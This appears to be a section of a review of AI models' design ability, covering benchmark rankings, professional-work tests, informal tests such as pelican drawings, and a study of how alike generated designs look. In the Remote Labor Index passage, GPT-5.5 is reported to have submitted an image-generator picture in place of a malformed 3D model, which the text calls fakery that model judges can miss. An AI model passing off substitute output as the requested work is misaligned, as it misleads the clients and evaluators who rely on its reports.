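The public and designers both ranked Anthropic's more expensive models higher, but the gaps are small. Fable 5.2 costs four times as much as Sonnet 5.5 and should win about 57% of votes against it in either group's ranking. If price reflects size, a much larger model brings a modest advantage, about as big as the one Sonnet 5.5 got from thinking longer. By contrast, the two groups disagreed on OpenAI's models. The public slightly preferred GPT-6 Astra to the much cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, while designers slightly preferred Sol.

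DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the only model in the designers' ranking whose size is reliable enough to use in this comparison. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest open models, but it came last of the 17 entries, with a score of 1121. Designers and the public can also disagree sharply about a model. Gemini 4 Carbon was almost level with Sonnet 5.5 on Arena but 301 points behind it with designers, a gap that implies designers would prefer Sonnet's work about 85% of the time.

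Rankings also depend on the type of task. On 20 June, the open model GLM-5.2 overtook Fable 5 on Design Arena, another public ranking, in a category where models build a page in a single attempt. Yet it was 61 points behind Fable on Arena, which includes jobs with several steps and tools. IT之家's *超越Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Design Arena attributed GLM-5.2's lead to its use of Tailwind, a popular library of ready-made styles, in 91% of sessions, compared with 57% for Fable. Fable may have lost votes because it used Tailwind less often, which a line in the prompt could change.

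Newer models do better on both appearance and usability. *WebCraftBench* (2026) had 17 models build 369 applications each, and in every family with more than one generation, the newer model scored higher overall. But the model that ranked first for appearance, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked sixth for usability.

### Professional work

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with experienced professionals on real work products, such as documents, spreadsheets and slides. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average, according to *GDPval* (2025). A professional in the same field ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and one by a model.

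The test's closest evidence on design is its breakdown by file type, since it does not report a result for design as a field. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint presentations and 46% on PDFs, but only 14% on plain text. Graders found Claude especially strong on visual quality, which may have helped it on PowerPoint presentations and PDFs. But the tasks also differ between file types, so the gap does not measure design skill alone.

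By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% on the GDPval test across all occupations (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). In *GDPval*, Patwardhan (2026) describes progress on the test as roughly linear over time and reports that more thinking, more context and better supporting software all raised scores. In June 2026, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 42 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a variant of the test, which Mowshowitz converts to a 56% win rate.

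The Remote Labor Index sets a higher standard and includes far more design. Its 240 freelance projects cover fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, animation, audio and web apps. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index launched, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects (6 of 240). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the latest results, in which Fable 5 reached 15.8% (about 38 projects), compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

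The best score rose sixfold in under eight months, but the models also had more help than before. Each worked with a critic, a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50, but its tokens cost twice as much as Opus 4.8's, so it could buy about one and a half times as many. The extra money probably explains only part of Fable's lead, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish within them. The index cannot show how much of the rest comes from size.

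Individual projects give a better idea of the quality. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable's version was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the evaluators still considered its crude, rounded prongs unprofessional. Another client wanted a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed and had no textures, so it supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator instead.

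A model judge can easily miss that kind of fakery, because detecting it requires opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about earlier models, which had together passed 3.3% of projects. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%. Human evaluators found a two- to two-and-a-half-fold improvement over the earlier models, but the judge's scores implied a sixfold one, which greatly overstated how fast design was improving.

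The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons like METR's, but the method didn't work because success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer. METR's finding that time horizons grow exponentially in software therefore cannot simply be extended to design.

Models also fall short in ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organisation's regular tasks, including graphic design. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

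### Claude Fable 5's map and games

Mollick's early tests of Fable 5 are some of the most vivid evidence for a leap in design. In One Useful Thing, he describes asking the model for a "fully researched and beautiful" isochronic map, which shows how far a traveller can get from a city in a given time. He wanted a unique design, a choice of cities and real data on flights, trains, driving and walking. He accepted Fable's suggestion to use the style of the first such map, made in 1881.

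Fable then worked alone for several hours. It started other AI agents, which Mollick believes were mostly the cheaper Claude Sonnet, to research travel times while it wrote the code. They collected data on more than 2,200 flights, railway timetables and road speeds. When Mollick noticed that times for places such as Greenland were only estimates, he told Fable to find real ones. It set up groups of agents to check one another's research and worked out details such as how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island. Mollick then asked for further changes, including other ways to display the data.

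He also asked for several games, including one about coin flips in the style of the card game Balatro. Each took one short prompt and a couple of follow-ups such as "make it better". Claude cannot generate images, so Fable had to build every picture and 3D object from code.

Mollick had tried the map on many earlier models, and none had done even a halfway useful job. That is good evidence that Fable, with its helpers and a person giving feedback, could do something new, but much weaker evidence about the effect of model size. The smaller Sonnet models seem to have done much of the research, and Fable's ability to direct them may come from training rather than size. Mollick also knew which model he was using and chose which results to show.

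A researcher could measure Fable's own contribution by giving Fable and an earlier model the same prompt, software, time and token budget, with no helpers or follow-up requests. Each model would make several maps, and judges who did not know which model made each map would score its appearance and separately check its travel times. A second round could allow helpers but put Sonnet in charge, to show how much the choice of lead model matters. The test would still not isolate the effect of model size, because it would compare two different products.

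### Pelicans on bicycles

Since October 2024, the software developer Simon Willison has asked most major models to draw an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. The task is hard because a model has to place every shape by writing coordinates, usually without seeing the result. The drawings are an informal record of progress that people can interpret without expertise.

One of the clearest jumps came in September 2026. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) compares pelicans drawn by GPT-6 Astra and three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, at every thinking setting. Sol's best pelican was "a bunch of abstract shapes". Astra's pelican at its lowest setting cost under 10 cents and was better than any of Sol's, so longer thinking cannot explain the difference. Longer thinking did help Astra, which reliably put the pelican's legs on the correct sides of the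 bicycle frame only at its maximum setting.

Better reasoning, newer training data and more parameters could all explain Astra's lead, and OpenAI has not published the size of either model. The drawings also provide no scale for measuring improvement, so nobody can tell whether Astra improved more on Sol than Sol did on its predecessors. Willison looks at very few drawings per model and knows which model made each one.

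Developers also have a reason to train their models for a test as famous as drawing a pelican on a bicycle. To check for this, Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, asked seven leading models to draw 48 combinations of animal and vehicle, such as otters on skateboards and whales in planes. A model judge scored the 1,008 drawings. Pelicans on bicycles scored no better than the other combinations would predict, so Castillo found no sign that developers had trained for the test.

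Even without cheating, the test has become less informative. Willison (2026) writes in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* that a model's ability to draw a pelican no longer correlates as closely with its ability at other tasks. He now finds the test most useful for comparing models in the same family, or one model at different thinking settings.

### Do generated designs look alike?

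Web designers often complain that AI-made pages all look the same. Dr. Web's *KI-Slop bekämpfen* lists purple gradients, the Inter typeface, and cards inside cards as the usual signs. A free tool that teaches coding agents to avoid these patterns has more than 27,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models' designs differ from one another. The researchers work for Kombai, which makes AI design tools, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They gave 15 models 80 pairs of briefs. The two briefs in a pair had the same purpose, such as a dashboard for tracking a queue, but were for different industries. A program compared the layout and colours of two designs at a time and scored their difference from 0 to 1. Its scores agreed fairly well with people's judgements of which designs were distinct.

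| Measure | Models | Human designers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from other models' designs for the same brief | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Difference between designs for two paired briefs | 0.581 | 0.902 |
| Share of the brief's requirements met | 93.4% to 99.2% | 98.0% |

The models followed instructions about as well as people did, but repeated themselves far more. Even for unrelated briefs, two designs by the same model differed by an average of 0.811, less than human designs for paired briefs did. The comparison may favour the people, who could adapt existing designs from public libraries. The two human designs in a pair may also have come from different designers, whereas the researchers compared each model with itself.

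More expensive models were not consistently more original. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $5.33 per design and ranked 12th for how much its designs differed from other models', while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 12 cents and ranked fourth. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed the most from other models' but changed the least between paired briefs, so it seems to apply its own strong style to everything. Rusia and colleagues did not record the models' sizes. They ran nearly every model at its highest thinking setting but left temperature and other sampling settings at their defaults. As with prose, different instructions might bring out more variety.

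Contra Labs' results suggest that professionals value originality, or something close to it. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 84 on its checklist of design faults and merits, while the human designs scored 74, according to IT之家's *匿名 AI 模型 Gestalt 登顶 Contra 前沿设计榜单*. Yet designers ranked the human work above both models in blind votes. The only AI system they preferred to the human work was Gestalt, an anonymous model that scored 83 on the checklist. Gestalt stood out on a detector for the typical look of AI design, which rated its work almost as free of that look as the human designs. Its developer has not revealed its own identity or the model's size.
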